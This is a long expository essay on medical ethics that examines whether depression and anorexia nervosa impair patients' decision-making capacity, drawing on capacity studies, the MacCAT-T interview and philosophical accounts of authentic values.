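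Halpern's example is a patient called Ms. G, whose case Hawkins (2023) later adapted, renaming her Donna, in *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity*. According to Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen (2013), in *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, Halpern takes the case to show that someone in this state may appear to deliberate, but a rigid conviction about the future governs the whole process. The person therefore cannot properly take in what the treatment might do for them.

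Suppose a man has just lost his sight and is certain he will never enjoy anything again. His doctor introduces him to three people who went blind at his age and now work, travel and see their friends. He agrees that they are happy but says he will be different. If he has a reason, for instance that he lives alone and they do not, he is weighing the evidence. If nothing he could learn would change his mind, he is in the state Halpern describes.

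This criterion does not depend on a diagnosis, since people without a mental illness can react to a crisis in the same way. The man can also still decide that life without sight is not worth living, as long as he can consider what such a life might be like. Hermann and colleagues nevertheless treat the theory as content-laden, because the assessor must apply a standard for how beliefs should respond to evidence. But assessors already apply such a standard when they test appreciation. Halpern extends it from beliefs about the illness to beliefs about how life will feel, where the evidence is much less certain.

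### Knowing the risks and not caring

Some depressed patients hold no false beliefs about their future but hardly care what happens to them. In 1997, the philosopher Carl Elliott asked whether severely depressed people can consent to research. In a trial of a drug that damages the liver in one person out of 50, a depressed patient might repeat the figure correctly, accept that the damage could happen to them, and sign the form because they would not mind if it did.

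According to Hindmarch and colleagues, Elliott would say that this patient appreciates the risk but does not care about it. Elliott held that people have capacity only if they can be accountable for their choices, which requires that they have at least a minimal concern for their own welfare and, separately, that the choices be truly theirs. Elliott was writing about people who agree to take part in research, and a researcher who is short of volunteers may have little reason to notice that one of them is indifferent to the risk.

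Hindmarch and colleagues question Elliott's condition. They think appreciation, if assessors interpret it broadly, could already include a minimal concern for oneself, and they cannot see how the condition differs from low self-esteem, which is common and does not by itself remove capacity. *Protecting subjects and fostering research. Striking the proper balance*, a commentary on Elliott's paper, objects that Elliott sometimes overlooks how widely depression varies in severity.

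A careless assessor might also mistake self-sacrifice for a lack of self-concern. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger accepts a risk to herself. Unlike the patient in the drug trial, she minds the risk but accepts it for the sake of something she cares about more. Elliott's condition is plausible only if it excludes just those people who do not mind the risk at all, so an assessor would have to ask why a person is willing to take it.

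The psychiatrist Abraham Rudnick (2002) described a patient who refused treatment out of similar indifference. She was 53 and had been in hospital for a year with severe depression. Electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain to cause a brief seizure, had improved her sleep and allowed her to read again. After eight sessions she refused to continue. She accepted that she was depressed and that more treatment might help, but she did not care whether it did. Her refusal followed logically from this, so she could have passed all four parts of the standard test.

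According to Hindmarch and colleagues, Rudnick argued that depression can disrupt a person's preferences while leaving the four abilities intact. Rudnick suggested comparing what the patient wants now with what the patient wanted when well. Doctors should respect the choice if the two agree, and otherwise treat the depression first and then ask again. A patient in a first episode may never have thought about the matter before, and Rudnick accepted that doctors should then do what is best for the patient until the patient recovers.

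The comparison works well for a patient who has had several episodes and has written down their wishes between episodes. Otherwise, the doctor has to treat the patient against their will to find out whether they were capable of refusing, and some patients will repeat the refusal once they are well. In the case Rudnick describes, the woman's son persuaded her to resume treatment. She stopped after 12 sessions, no better and again refusing treatment, and Rudnick could not say whether she had been competent.

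### When every future looks the same

A person may care about getting well but be unable to see recovery as a real possibility. The psychiatrist Gerben Meynen (2011) argued that competent people see the world as a network of possibilities, each leading to others. Someone who thinks about taking antibiotics, for example, also thinks of going home, and then of seeing a sister or planting the garden. Mood affects which of these seem possible, so a depressed person may be able to list them all without feeling that any is open to them. Meynen reached this view through philosophical analysis and, as Hindmarch and colleagues note, thought it needed to be tested and made more specific.

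Owen, Martin and Gergel (2018), in *Misevaluating the Future*, interviewed 18 patients about treatment decisions they were facing. Six had severe depression, six had mild to moderate depression, and six were in hospital with mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. Each patient typically talked for one to two hours and had a second interview within a few days.

The patients with milder depression were still pessimistic. One called the future bleak. Another expected the pain to go on but hoped that treatment would bring happiness on most days. These patients could see a difference between a future with treatment and one without it, so they had two distinct options to choose between.

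For the severely depressed patients, every future seemed equally dark. One lay in his room feeling ready for death. Another had recovered from an earlier episode and agreed that treatment must have caused the recovery. When the interviewer asked whether it could work again, the patient was sure it could not. Owen and colleagues call this a failure of inductive reasoning. The patient remembered the past correctly but could not use it to judge what might happen next. The manic patients made the opposite mistake. They remembered their previous episodes accurately, but the future looked so bright that the episodes seemed irrelevant.

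In an earlier analysis, published in 2015 and based on interviews with seven severely depressed patients and six with milder depression, Owen's group divided the ability to think about the future into four parts. A person making a decision normally feels that the future is open, that the choice will help to shape it, that some outcomes would be better than others, and that they can imagine those outcomes in some detail. Several of the severely depressed patients said they hoped to recover, but when the interviewer asked what life would be like in a year, they fell silent or said they could not picture it.

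One patient in the earlier analysis said he saw no future, yet he negotiated with the interviewer about when he could go back to his room and take a shower. He could tell better options from worse ones for the next hour but not for his treatment. Four psychiatrists read the full transcript, and all judged that he could decide whether to take part in the research but not whether to accept treatment. A general question about hope would not have revealed this difference. Owen and colleagues advise assessors to ask how the patient thinks each option would turn out, and whether past recoveries bear on the present decision.

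The interviews give the clearest account so far of what may go wrong, but they cannot show how often it happens. For the 2018 study, one psychiatrist selected the patients, rated their symptoms and interviewed them. Three of the six severely depressed patients had psychotic features, so the existing test of appreciation might have identified them anyway. Owen and colleagues also acknowledge a problem with value neutrality. A believer who is certain of salvation or damnation also has a fixed view of the future, and calling that view acceptable but the depressed patient's a symptom may itself be a value judgement.

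### Most people predict their feelings badly

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own future feelings an affective forecast. Healthy people are bad at these forecasts, and usually expect an event to affect them more strongly and for longer than it does. A healthy man who says he could never be happy in a wheelchair is quite likely to be wrong, but nobody would take away his right to make decisions for that reason. A test that takes this right from a depressed patient over a similar mistake is unfair to people with depression, while one that takes it from everybody who makes the mistake violates inclusivity.

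Gough (2025) points out in *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* that optimists and pessimists judge probabilities differently and consider different outcomes, yet most of them can decide for themselves. Critics of the standard tests must therefore explain which emotional influences remove capacity and how strong they have to be, not just show that an emotion influences a decision.

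Halpern asks whether a belief would respond to evidence, and Owen and colleagues ask whether the patient can see any difference in value between possible futures, so both can answer that they do not require accurate forecasts. The man who dreads a wheelchair would probably pass both tests. He might become less certain after talking to people who use one, and he can imagine some lives in a wheelchair being better than others. Owen's patients with milder depression also passed, despite their bleak expectations.

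This answer has merit, but researchers have not tested it on the people most relevant to the objection. The 2018 study had no healthy comparison group, so it doesn't show how many ordinary people would fail. Many would probably fail in the first days after a death or a terrible diagnosis, when they cannot believe that they will ever feel better. If their decision can wait, postponing it may be better than making a formal finding of incapacity, though the professor with the aneurysm had less time to wait.

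### What the capacity studies found

Defenders of the standard tests can cite studies in which most depressed patients did well. Hindmarch and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2012, found 1,585 papers and included 17, of which seven were ethical analyses and the rest reported data. The main results vary with the patients and the method.

| Depressed participants | Decision | Method | Result |
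|---|---|---|---|
| 26 women treated as outpatients (1999) | Joining a psychotherapy study | Research version of the MacArthur interview | Average scores of 23.3 out of 26 for understanding, 4.9 out of 6 for appreciation and 6.5 out of 8 for reasoning |
| 40 inpatients with severe depression (2003) | Electroconvulsive therapy | MacCAT-T | No appreciation score below 2 out of 4 |
| 35 inpatients (2003) | Treatment | MacCAT-T with cutoffs | Up to 20 percent impaired |
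| The same 35 inpatients | Treatment | Doctor's own judgement | 2.9 percent lacked capacity |
| 96 inpatients (1994 and 1996) | Electroconvulsive therapy | Doctor's own judgement | 21.9 percent lacked capacity |
| 67 inpatients (2008) | Medication or hospital care | Clinician's judgement guided by the MacCAT-T | 31 percent lacked capacity |

The 1999 study, by Appelbaum, Grisso and others, is the most reassuring. Its participants had moderate depression, and the severity of their symptoms made no significant difference to their scores. But they had all already agreed to join the psychotherapy study and had heard it fully explained twice before the interview. *The Challenge to Psychiatry as Society's Agent for Mental Illness Treatment*, a commentary on the results, cautions that they may not apply to people with severe or psychotic depression.

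*Competence of mentally ill patients* (Vollmann, Bauer and colleagues, 2003) is the study of 35 inpatients with depression. When the researchers combined all their standards, they classed seven of the 35 as impaired, while the doctors in charge thought that only one lacked capacity. On the same combined standard, they classed 53.5 percent of patients with schizophrenia and 67.7 percent of those with dementia as impaired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this study, the 1999 study and the 1995 MacArthur study as reporting that depressed patients compare well with matched controls. However, the 1999 study had no control group, and Vollmann and colleagues compared depressed patients with people who had other disorders. The MacArthur study included healthy volunteers, who did clearly better than the depressed patients.

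Severe depression is more worrying than mild depression. In the research that produced the 31 percent figure, patients with a more depressed mood were considerably more likely to lack capacity. *Psychosocial Predictors of Healthcare Decision-Making Capacity in Older Adults* reports a similar pattern outside hospital. Among older people with normal cognition, depressive symptoms were associated with lower capacity, but the few participants with clinically elevated symptoms accounted for the association. Anxiety did not significantly predict capacity, which is some reassurance about ordinary worry but little guide to the capacity of a patient in a panic, such as one who flees from a needle.

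### Why both sides cite the same scores

Defenders of the four-abilities model conclude from depressed patients' high interview scores that most of them can decide for themselves, while critics conclude that the interview misses how depression affects a decision. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the defenders' conclusion depends on already accepting the model. High scores do not contradict the critics, who never claimed that depressed patients cannot understand or reason. But the scores do not support the critics either, because patients with no problem would also score well.

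The two sides also often discuss different people. The critics write about exceptional patients such as Ms. G, while the studies report averages for groups in which many people were only moderately ill and some were deciding about low-risk research. If one patient in 20 had the problem Halpern describes, the average would hardly change.

Hindmarch and colleagues nevertheless think the interview measures appreciation poorly in depression. American courts developed the idea of appreciation largely in cases about antipsychotic drugs, where the patient often denied being ill, whereas depressed people usually know they are ill. Insight (awareness of one's illness) was a good guide to capacity in schizophrenia and mania but a poor one in depression. Owen and colleagues suggest this is because being ill fits the future a severely depressed person expects, while a manic person cannot reconcile it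 with a future in which everything goes well.

The MacCAT-T manual partly allows for this by letting an assessor give no credit for appreciation if severe depression strongly influences a patient's denial that treatment could help. A defender of the test could therefore say that the professor would get no credit, at least if the assessor recognized his depression. The instruction would not apply to Rudnick's patient, who agreed that the treatment might help. It also gives assessors little guidance on telling a depressed opinion from a merely gloomy one.

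Researchers could learn more by asking patients again after they recover. Rudnick cited research on seriously ill people with mild to moderate depression, who mostly kept the same preferences about treatment and death after their mood improved. In one study of patients' wishes about life-sustaining treatment, only the most severely depressed wanted more of it after recovery. These findings support the defenders on mild depression and the critics on severe depression. A changed preference does not prove incapacity, however, since people can change their minds for good reasons, and recovery may be one of them.

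Depressed patients can regain capacity soon enough to make a delayed decision themselves. In a study that Hindmarch and colleagues review, depressed inpatients who lacked capacity had about five times the odds of regaining it within a month as patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder. The study included only 16 depressed patients, so the figure is very uncertain, but it suggests that a doctor should ask whether a decision can wait before asking who should make it.

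### Chronic depression and terminal illness

Waiting is less useful when someone has been depressed for 20 years. According to Hermann and colleagues, Rudnick concedes that in chronic depression the changed preferences can become so much a part of the person that it is hard to call them foreign. There may be no healthy period to compare them with. The test of inductive reasoning has a similar weakness, because all the depressed patients in the 2018 study had been through earlier episodes. A person who has never recovered and has tried six treatments without success is reasoning normally in expecting the seventh to fail.

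That person might still fail Owen's other test if they could see no difference between a future with less pain and one with more. But a clinician could no longer cite a forgotten recovery as evidence that depression was distorting the person's judgement. The case for overriding a refusal is therefore weaker in chronic depression than in a first or second episode, even though the suffering may be worse.

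Hopelessness can also be realistic. Appelbaum and Roth warned in 1982 that depression is harder to recognize than any other cause of treatment refusal, because the doctor thinks, "Just the way I would think if it happened to me." Hindmarch and colleagues recount the case of John Smith, who had severe depression and worsening but treatable respiratory failure. His doctors knew that he was depressed, but nobody tried to treat the depression. He refused medical treatment and died.

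A dying patient who expects to die is not mistaken, so an assessor can learn more by asking what the patient wants from the time left. Someone with a few weeks to live may have no hope of a cure and still want to be at home, have less pain or see a daughter once more. A patient who is indifferent to all of these has lost more than the hope of recovery. Even then, the assessor should be careful, because exhaustion and pain can make anyone stop caring about such things, and some people are ready to die.

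Hermann and colleagues report that Halpern would not call a depressed person incapable merely for undervaluing life. In Halpern's view, doctors should respect the person's choice if they have the usual cognitive abilities and respond to evidence. A young patient might, for example, refuse antibiotics because life seems hopeless. Halpern would let the refusal stand if the patient could seriously consider that the depression might lift and still judged the life ahead not worth having, but would find that the patient lacked capacity if they could not consider that possibility at all.

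Halpern's test keeps the doctor from deciding how much a life is worth, as value neutrality requires. But a patient like Rudnick's, who accepted the evidence and did not care, would pass it. Elliott would say that this patient could not decide for herself. A doctor who agrees with Elliott has to know how much concern for oneself is enough, and Hindmarch and colleagues found that nobody had defined that ability precisely enough to measure it.

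## Values that change with anorexia nervosa

Unlike Rudnick's patient, who accepted that treatment might help her but did not care, people with anorexia nervosa often care intensely about something that may kill them. Anorexia is an eating disorder in which a person intensely fears gaining weight and eats so little that they starve. It usually begins in adolescence, and most patients are female. People with anorexia die at more than five times the expected rate, and only about half of adults recover completely. Many resist treatment, especially when its main aim is weight gain.

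Psychiatrists call anorexia nervosa ego-syntonic, meaning that patients endorse their symptoms on reflection and see them as consistent with their goals. A person with anorexia may be proud of how little they eat, whereas a person who washes their hands compulsively usually wishes they could stop. An assessor who asks a patient with anorexia what matters to them may therefore get a clear answer that supports refusing treatment.

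### Ten patients who did well in the interview

The psychiatrist Jacinta Tan, with Anne Stewart, Ray Fitzpatrick and Tony Hope, published the study that started this debate in 2006. According to *But I Don't Feel It* (Vollmann, 2006), they had noticed in their clinical work that the MacCAT-T might not suit patients with anorexia nervosa. They gave the test and five short symptom questionnaires to ten female patients aged 13 to 21. They also interviewed the patients and eight sets of parents at length, looking for anything in the patients' thinking that might affect their competence to refuse treatment.

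The patients did well on the MacCAT-T. According to *Appreciating anorexia* (Grisso and Appelbaum, 2006), a commentary on the study, they generally understood anorexia and its possible effects, had no trouble reasoning about treatment, and usually did not deny having a disorder. But in the interviews, Tan and colleagues found difficulties with thinking and changes in what the patients valued. Some ranked being thin above their friends, their education or their life.

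A patient like this might say that she has anorexia, that her heart could stop if she goes on starving, that treatment would probably save her, and that she refuses it because it would also make her fat. Like the depressed patient who refused antibiotics, she would pass the interview.

Charland concluded that the MacCAT-T may not be a valid measure of competence in some cases of anorexia, because a valid test has to cover every element of what it measures. This follows only if the patients were not competent to decide, which a defender of the four-abilities model would deny. The study also had no comparison group, and many healthy teenagers have unsettled values. It shows that patients can score well on the test while giving thinness extreme priority, but a sample of ten is too small to estimate how often this happens.

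### Seventy women at a Dutch clinic

Elzakkers, Danner and colleagues (2016), in *Mental capacity to consent to treatment in anorexia nervosa*, studied 70 women with severe anorexia at a specialist centre in the Netherlands. On average the women were 27 years old and had been ill for almost nine years. Their average body mass index was 15.5, and the normal range starts at 18.5.

Experienced psychiatrists judged that 46 of the women had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. Yager, Gaudiani and Treem (2022), in *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance*, give the MacCAT-T results as 43 and 25. The totals are almost identical, but the two methods often classed different women as having diminished capacity. *Assessment of mental capacity to consent to treatment in anorexia nervosa* (2018) reports a kappa of 0.23 for their agreement,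 where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The published figures imply that about 11 women failed the psychiatrist's assessment but passed the MacCAT-T interview, and that about 13 did the reverse.

The 11 patients might support the critics' view, if they have a problem that doctors can see but the interview doesn't detect. The other 13 are harder for the critics to explain, because the interview was stricter than the doctors in those cases. The low agreement may also just mean that one of the methods is unreliable, and psychiatrists who assess capacity without a structured interview often disagree with each other.

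The two groups, as the psychiatrists divided them, compared as follows at the start.

| | Full capacity | Diminished capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 16.1 | 14.2 |
| Previous treatment for an eating disorder | 65% | 91% |
| Living on welfare benefits | 11% | 53% |
| MacCAT-T appreciation, out of 4 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Years of illness | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| Severity of eating-disorder symptoms | 3.7 | 3.5 |
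| Depression score | 28.8 | 32.1 |
| Difficulty identifying and describing feelings | 61.4 | 61.2 |

Only the differences in the first four rows were statistically significant. Elzakkers and colleagues also found that women with diminished capacity did worse on tests of set-shifting, the ability to change approach when a rule changes. Low weight did not always mean diminished capacity, since psychiatrists judged that 43 percent of the women with a body mass index below 15 had full capacity.

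The two groups had equally severe symptoms on a measure that includes how much weight and body shape matter to the patient. If the psychiatrists had been picking out the women with the strongest anorexic values, the groups' scores would probably have differed. This evidence is indirect, because nobody asked the women to rank thinness against other things.

The emotional measures also explained little at the start. Women with diminished capacity were not significantly more depressed or anxious than the other women. Their net score on the Iowa Gambling Task was lower (5.9 against 19.0), but the difference was not statistically significant.

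The researchers followed the 70 women for two years, and 50 completed the study. The gap between the two groups on the gambling task widened. Depression and anxiety improved about equally in both groups, but only the women with full capacity became better at identifying and describing their feelings. After two years, 54 percent of the diminished-capacity group had not recovered even partly, compared with 27 percent of the full-capacity group, although about the same share of each group had recovered fully. Two women whom the psychiatrists had judged to have diminished capacity died, one in the first year and the other after the study ended.

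van Elburg, Danner and colleagues (2021), in *Mental Capacity, Decision-Making and Emotion Dysregulation in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa*, infer that depression, anxiety and difficulty describing feelings cannot fully account for diminished capacity. They suggest that an inability to tolerate uncertainty may contribute, but nobody had measured it in these women. A bad outcome also doesn't prove that the psychiatrists were right about capacity, because a very ill person can have a poor prognosis and still decide well.

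The study is also limited because the argument about anorexic values is mainly about people who refuse treatment, and 92 percent of the women followed the treatment advice. At least 18 of the 24 women with diminished capacity must therefore have followed it.

### The argument from pathological values

Tan and colleagues suggested that some of the values they heard about were pathological. As the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, summarizes Tan's view, the high value placed on thinness belongs to the disorder and not to the person. The argument can be set out in four steps:

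1. A person has the capacity to refuse treatment only if the refusal does not depend on values that a mental disorder has produced.
2. In some patients, anorexia produces a ranking of thinness above health or life.
3. Some of these patients refuse treatment because of that ranking, and would accept treatment without it.
4. These patients therefore lack the capacity to refuse, even if they have all four abilities.

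The argument is meant to respect value neutrality by considering where a value came from instead of whether it is good. Harcarik and colleagues think that calling a preference for thinness pathological still judges its content. In practice they have a point, because doctors look for a disorder when they already dislike the choice. Suppose a man first became interested in charity during a manic episode and now wants to give blood. Few doctors would question his capacity, although a disorder produced the value.

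Patients with anorexia also refuse treatment for reasons other than a wish to be thin. In *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa*, Elwyn (2023) describes developing an eating disorder at age eight and undergoing years of treatment that included physical restraint and forced medication. Clinicians repeatedly predicted that Elwyn would die. Elwyn writes that these predictions were sometimes the reason for not engaging with treatment.

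Yager and colleagues propose that doctors should treat a small group of patients with anorexia as terminally ill. These patients are over 30, have capacity, and have concluded after years of good treatment that more would only prolong their suffering. *Terminal anorexia treatment refusal and decision making capacity* objects that the proposal presents the refusal of treatment as both a result of malnutrition and illness and a competent decision. This tension is serious if starvation has clouded the patient's thinking, but less so if the illness has only given the patient bad experiences of treatment, since anyone might refuse a ninth hospital stay after eight had failed. Step 3 is therefore true of only some patients, and an assessor has to find out what each refusal depends on.

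### Whether appreciation already covers these patients

Grisso and Appelbaum replied that appreciation, properly applied, already identifies the patients Tan was worried about. Other writers on anorexia give this reply some support. *First, do no harm*, a response to the proposal about terminal anorexia, notes that patients are often good at listing the risks and benefits of treatment but do not see how the information applies to them. The review *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* reports a similar argument, that many patients clearly do not want to die but may not believe that death is close. A girl may agree that starvation can stop the heart but be sure that hers is fine because she still goes running. Her belief about herself is false, so an assessor can find that she lacks appreciation without judging her values.

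In the Dutch study, appreciation was also the ability that separated the two groups, but the difference was small. The women with diminished capacity averaged 3.5 out of 4 at the start, though this fell to 2.9 after two years. A defender could say that the MacCAT-T does not test appreciation thoroughly enough, and that a better interview would find more failures.

Whether Grisso and Appelbaum's reply would answer Tan depends on what appreciation means. Van Elburg and colleagues describe it as the value patients assign to the illness or the treatment, which is much more than accepting the facts. On their definition, a patient who knows that she will die and still puts thinness first may lack appreciation, but the assessor has to judge her ranking to say so. That would accept Tan's conclusion in different terms. If appreciation covers only factual beliefs, an assessor would identify the girl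 who thinks her heart is fine but miss the patient who believes everything her doctors tell her and prefers to stay thin. The reply probably works for many real patients, but nobody knows how many believe their doctors and still prefer to stay thin.

*Beyond Principles* (Tsigkaropoulou, Gonidakis and Michopoulos, 2026) reports that psychiatrists still debate whether extreme denial of the illness, or a distorted view of one's own body, comes close to delusion. If it does, the appreciation criterion applies to these patients much as it applied to the man with schizophrenia in *In re Roe*. But a delusion is a false belief, and a patient can value thinness above life without holding one.

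### Which ability is missing

The philosopher Demian Whiting objected in 2009 that pathological values leave the four abilities undamaged, so a patient with such values can still have capacity. Tan, Stewart and Hope replied that competence is a broader concept than the four abilities. Neither position can settle the dispute alone. Whiting is right if capacity consists only of the four abilities, but Tan's patients raised the question of whether it does.

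Whiting's objection exposes a gap in the argument. Capacity is an ability, so anyone who says that a patient lacks it should be able to say what she cannot do. Saying that her values come from her illness gives their cause but does not identify an inability. Perhaps she cannot give weight to anything except thinness, even to things she still cares about. The poor set-shifting in the Dutch study fits this idea, but switching between rules in a laboratory test is very different from deciding whether thinness matters more than staying alive.

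Tan and colleagues titled an earlier reply to their critics *Studying Penguins to Understand Birds*. The comparison suggests why an unusual disorder might matter to a general theory. Someone who had seen only sparrows might think that all birds fly until they saw a penguin. Similarly, a model of capacity that grew largely out of court cases about antipsychotic drugs may omit something that people with psychosis seldom lose. But anorexia can show that the model is incomplete only if both sides agree that the patients lack capacity, and they disagree about that.

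### A disorder partly defined by values

The claim that anorexia causes a patient to overvalue thinness may be circular. According to Evans, in *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values*, philosophers have argued that anorexia partly consists of such values. Evans takes two examples from the philosopher Jennifer Radden: that being thin matters more than anything, even at the risk of death, and that starving oneself is an achievement. If doctors diagnose anorexia partly because a patient has these values, saying that anorexia caused the values explains little. Evans also points out that the label "pathological" comes from psychiatry. Psychiatrists therefore cannot justify overriding a patient by the label alone.

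Evidence could resolve the circularity. *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* (Takimoto, 2022) defines psychopathological values as values that anorexia causes and that recovery can change. On this definition, researchers could test whether the values appear as a person starves and fade as they regain weight.

A fair test would need a careful definition of recovery. In the Dutch follow-up study, full remission required a normal weight, the return of menstruation and the absence of disabling anorexic thoughts. If recovery is defined to include giving up anorexic thinking, the values will seem to disappear with recovery whatever caused them. Researchers would have to ask patients what they value after their weight has been restored.

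Even a good result would not be enough, because people also give up values for other reasons. A woman who leaves a strict religious sect may be horrified by what she would once have died for, but that doesn't mean she lacked capacity while she belonged to it. Evans compares a patient with anorexia to a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. Both have deep and lasting commitments and disagree with their doctors about what is worth dying for. A supporter of Tan could reasonably answer that starvation changes how the brain works in a way that a religious upbringing does not. That answer depends on evidence about how starvation affects values, and calling the values "pathological" does not support it.

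The rule that a diagnosis alone never shows incapacity creates a further problem. If anorexia partly consists of pathological values, then every patient has them, and every patient who refuses treatment because of them lacks capacity. The diagnosis would then be almost enough to show incapacity. Suppose a jockey without anorexia starves himself to stay in racing, knows that it may kill him, and refuses treatment because he would rather die than give up his career. He and a patient with anorexia could give an assessor nearly the same answers, but only the patient would lose the right to decide.

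Tan and colleagues made a weaker claim, that anorexia may compromise competence in ways the legal tests miss. This allows that some patients with the disorder are competent to refuse treatment. The Dutch psychiatrists evidently thought such patients existed, since they judged that about two thirds of the women had full capacity. A cautious version of the argument is therefore compatible with the rule, but only if the assessor shows in each case that the disorder produced the value and that the value produced the refusal. The MacCAT-T has no questions to establish either point.

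### Feeling fat and knowing otherwise

Tan's group later paid more attention to how anxiety shapes what patients say they want. In *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity*, Hope, Tan and colleagues (2013) used detailed interviews with females aged 15 to 26 to argue that anorexia can compromise a person's autonomy in four ways, especially over eating and weight. It can weaken control over one's actions. Anxiety can dominate a person's beliefs, so that the real grounds for a decision differ from the reasons the person gives. The conflict between feeling and evidence can make beliefs and preferences unstable, and this instability raises doubts about which of them are authentic.

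Grounds and reasons can differ when a patient knows from her weight chart that she is dangerously thin, but still feels fat and is terrified by the thought of a meal. She cannot justify refusing food by saying that she is fat, so she says that she prefers to be this thin, and may sincerely believe it. On Hope and colleagues' account, the fear came first and she formed the preference to make sense of it.

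The patient's feeling of fatness blurs the line between beliefs, which the standard tests examine, and values, which they do not. The feeling is about a fact, the size of her body, and the chart does not change it. But she passes the test of appreciation because she doesn't assert the feeling as a belief. She instead asserts a preference, which value neutrality protects, although the preference might disappear if she stopped feeling fat.

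Two careful assessors could therefore disagree about her. One might say that at some level she still believes she is fat, and that her refusal depends on this false belief. The other might take her at her word and record that she has an unusual value. Her answers in the interview fit both interpretations. She also differs from Halpern's patients, whose beliefs do not respond to evidence, because her stated belief has responded to it even though her fear has not.

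Hope and colleagues' account also poses a problem for the argument from pathological values. According to step 3, the patient refuses because she ranks thinness above life. If she invented this ranking to explain a refusal that fear had already produced, the ranking did not cause the refusal, and removing it would not make her eat.

Healthy people also invent reasons. A man who is afraid of the dentist may say that he is too busy to go, and believe it, but nobody would declare him incapable. Hope and colleagues claim only that some of the problems they describe reduce competence. Instability is the easiest of these for an assessor to check. A patient may want treatment in the morning, refuse it when lunch arrives and want it again by evening, and an assessor who interviewed her only once would miss the change. But Harcarik and colleagues note that many patients with anorexia want both to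 be thin and to stay alive, and that most people who face a hard decision have conflicting values, so ambivalence alone is too common to count as evidence of incapacity.

Some patients have a problem of control instead. *Problems of Control*, a legal analysis, reports that participants in Tan's studies found it very hard to eat or accept treatment even when they wanted to, a difficulty that English judges have also treated as relevant to capacity. van Elburg and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with an invented patient, Emma, who is 39 and has had anorexia since she was 15. She does not want to die, but she cannot change how she eats. A doctor who looked for a pathological value behind her behaviour might well miss the problem, because Emma already wants what the doctor wants for her.

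### What doctors believe about capacity in anorexia

Tan and Hope's group surveyed British psychiatrists in *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* (2008). One question concerned Mandy, a fictional patient with anorexia who could understand the risks of refusing treatment. About 72 percent agreed, at least slightly, that her anorexia almost certainly compromised her competence. A similar share agreed that patients refuse treatment under the influence of the disorder, so their refusal does not fully reflect their true wishes.

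Agreeing with the statement about Mandy comes very close to inferring incapacity from a diagnosis. Most psychiatrists agreed with it to some degree, though only 23 percent agreed strongly. The general psychiatrists were much more willing to doubt capacity than the Dutch specialists, who examined real patients and found diminished capacity in a third of them. One reason may be that general psychiatrists see few patients with anorexia.

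Takimoto later gave doctors who treat eating disorders in three countries a description of a patient who was refusing treatment.

| | Japan | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who replied | 53 | 85 | 85 |
| Judged that the patient had full capacity | 6 | 12 | 13 |
| Judged that capacity was diminished but not lost | 35 | 46 | 42 |
| Judged that the patient lacked capacity | 12 | 27 | 30 |
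| Would respect the refusal, among those who thought some capacity remained | 7 of 41 | 30 of 58 | 37 of 55 |

Among the British and American doctors, Takimoto found that 77 percent of those who thought the patient lacked capacity considered psychopathological values important when assessing such patients, compared with 57 percent of the others. The doctors who thought she had capacity put more weight on the ability to express a choice. Takimoto concluded that the assessment may need to include psychopathological values.

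The survey is better evidence of how doctors think than of how they should assess capacity. The fact that doctors already use a criterion does not show that it identifies the right patients. Some may have decided that the patient ought to be treated and then named her values as the reason. More than half of the doctors who thought she could decide also considered such values important, so doctors who agreed on the criterion still reached different verdicts.

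Tsigkaropoulou and colleagues suggest that the doctors' own emotions help to explain such differences. They argue that a clinician responsible for a starving patient has automatic thoughts and fears that can affect how they apply ethical principles, and recommend that clinicians examine these reactions in supervision. They based their framework on a literature review and have not tested whether it makes assessments more consistent.

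Many doctors would override a patient's refusal of treatment even if they thought she had capacity. *Indications for involuntary hospitalization for refusal of treatment in severe anorexia nervosa* reports the views of 73 members of the Japanese boards that review psychiatric detention. Twenty-five thought the patient in a sample case lacked capacity, and 22 of them attributed this to the psychology of anorexia, such as the desire to be thin. Of the 48 who thought she had capacity, 40 still said her refusal should not be respected.

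## Whether a value must be the person's own

Tan and colleagues' argument about anorexia depends on distinguishing the patient's own values from those that belong to her illness. Philosophers disagree about what makes a value authentic, or the person's own. If capacity required authenticity, people without a mental disorder would have to meet that requirement too.

Ahlin (2017), in *The impossibility of reliably determining the authenticity of desires*, imagines a ballet dancer called Anna who has moved across the country to train at the best schools and has put dancing ahead of her relationships. She injures her leg and refuses a minor operation, although without it she risks an amputation that would end her career. She has all four abilities, no disorder affects her thinking, and nobody is pressuring her. Her doctor thinks Anna is not being herself. As things stand, the doctor must accept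 her refusal. If consent and refusal also had to be authentic, the doctor could set her refusal aside and operate.

### Endorsement, history and fit

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as wishing not to want the drug. In Frankfurt's example, quoted on a Pomona College course page, an unwilling addict can say that what moves him to take the drug is "a force other than his own". If another addict is glad to have the craving, the craving is his own. An assessor using this endorsement test would ask whether the patient wants to be moved by the desire behind the choice.

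One weakness is that a brainwashed person might endorse every desire the brainwasher had planted. John Christman therefore added a condition about the history of the desire. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, considers this a crucial advance. In the version given in *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993), the condition is met if the person did not resist the development of the desire while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. In a later version, the person must be able to reflect on how they acquired the desire without feeling alienated from it. An assessor would tell the patient what is known about where the value came from and see whether the patient still accepted it. Tan and colleagues used a simpler history test, which treats a view as authentic if the person would hold it, or did hold it, without the disorder.

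An assessor could instead check whether the value fits the rest of the person's life. According to Ahlin, Miller wrote in 1981 that an authentic action is consistent with the person's attitudes, values, dispositions and plans. Miller would call an action inauthentic only if it was unusual, important and unexplained. Anna's refusal would be inauthentic by this test unless she could give a reason for it.

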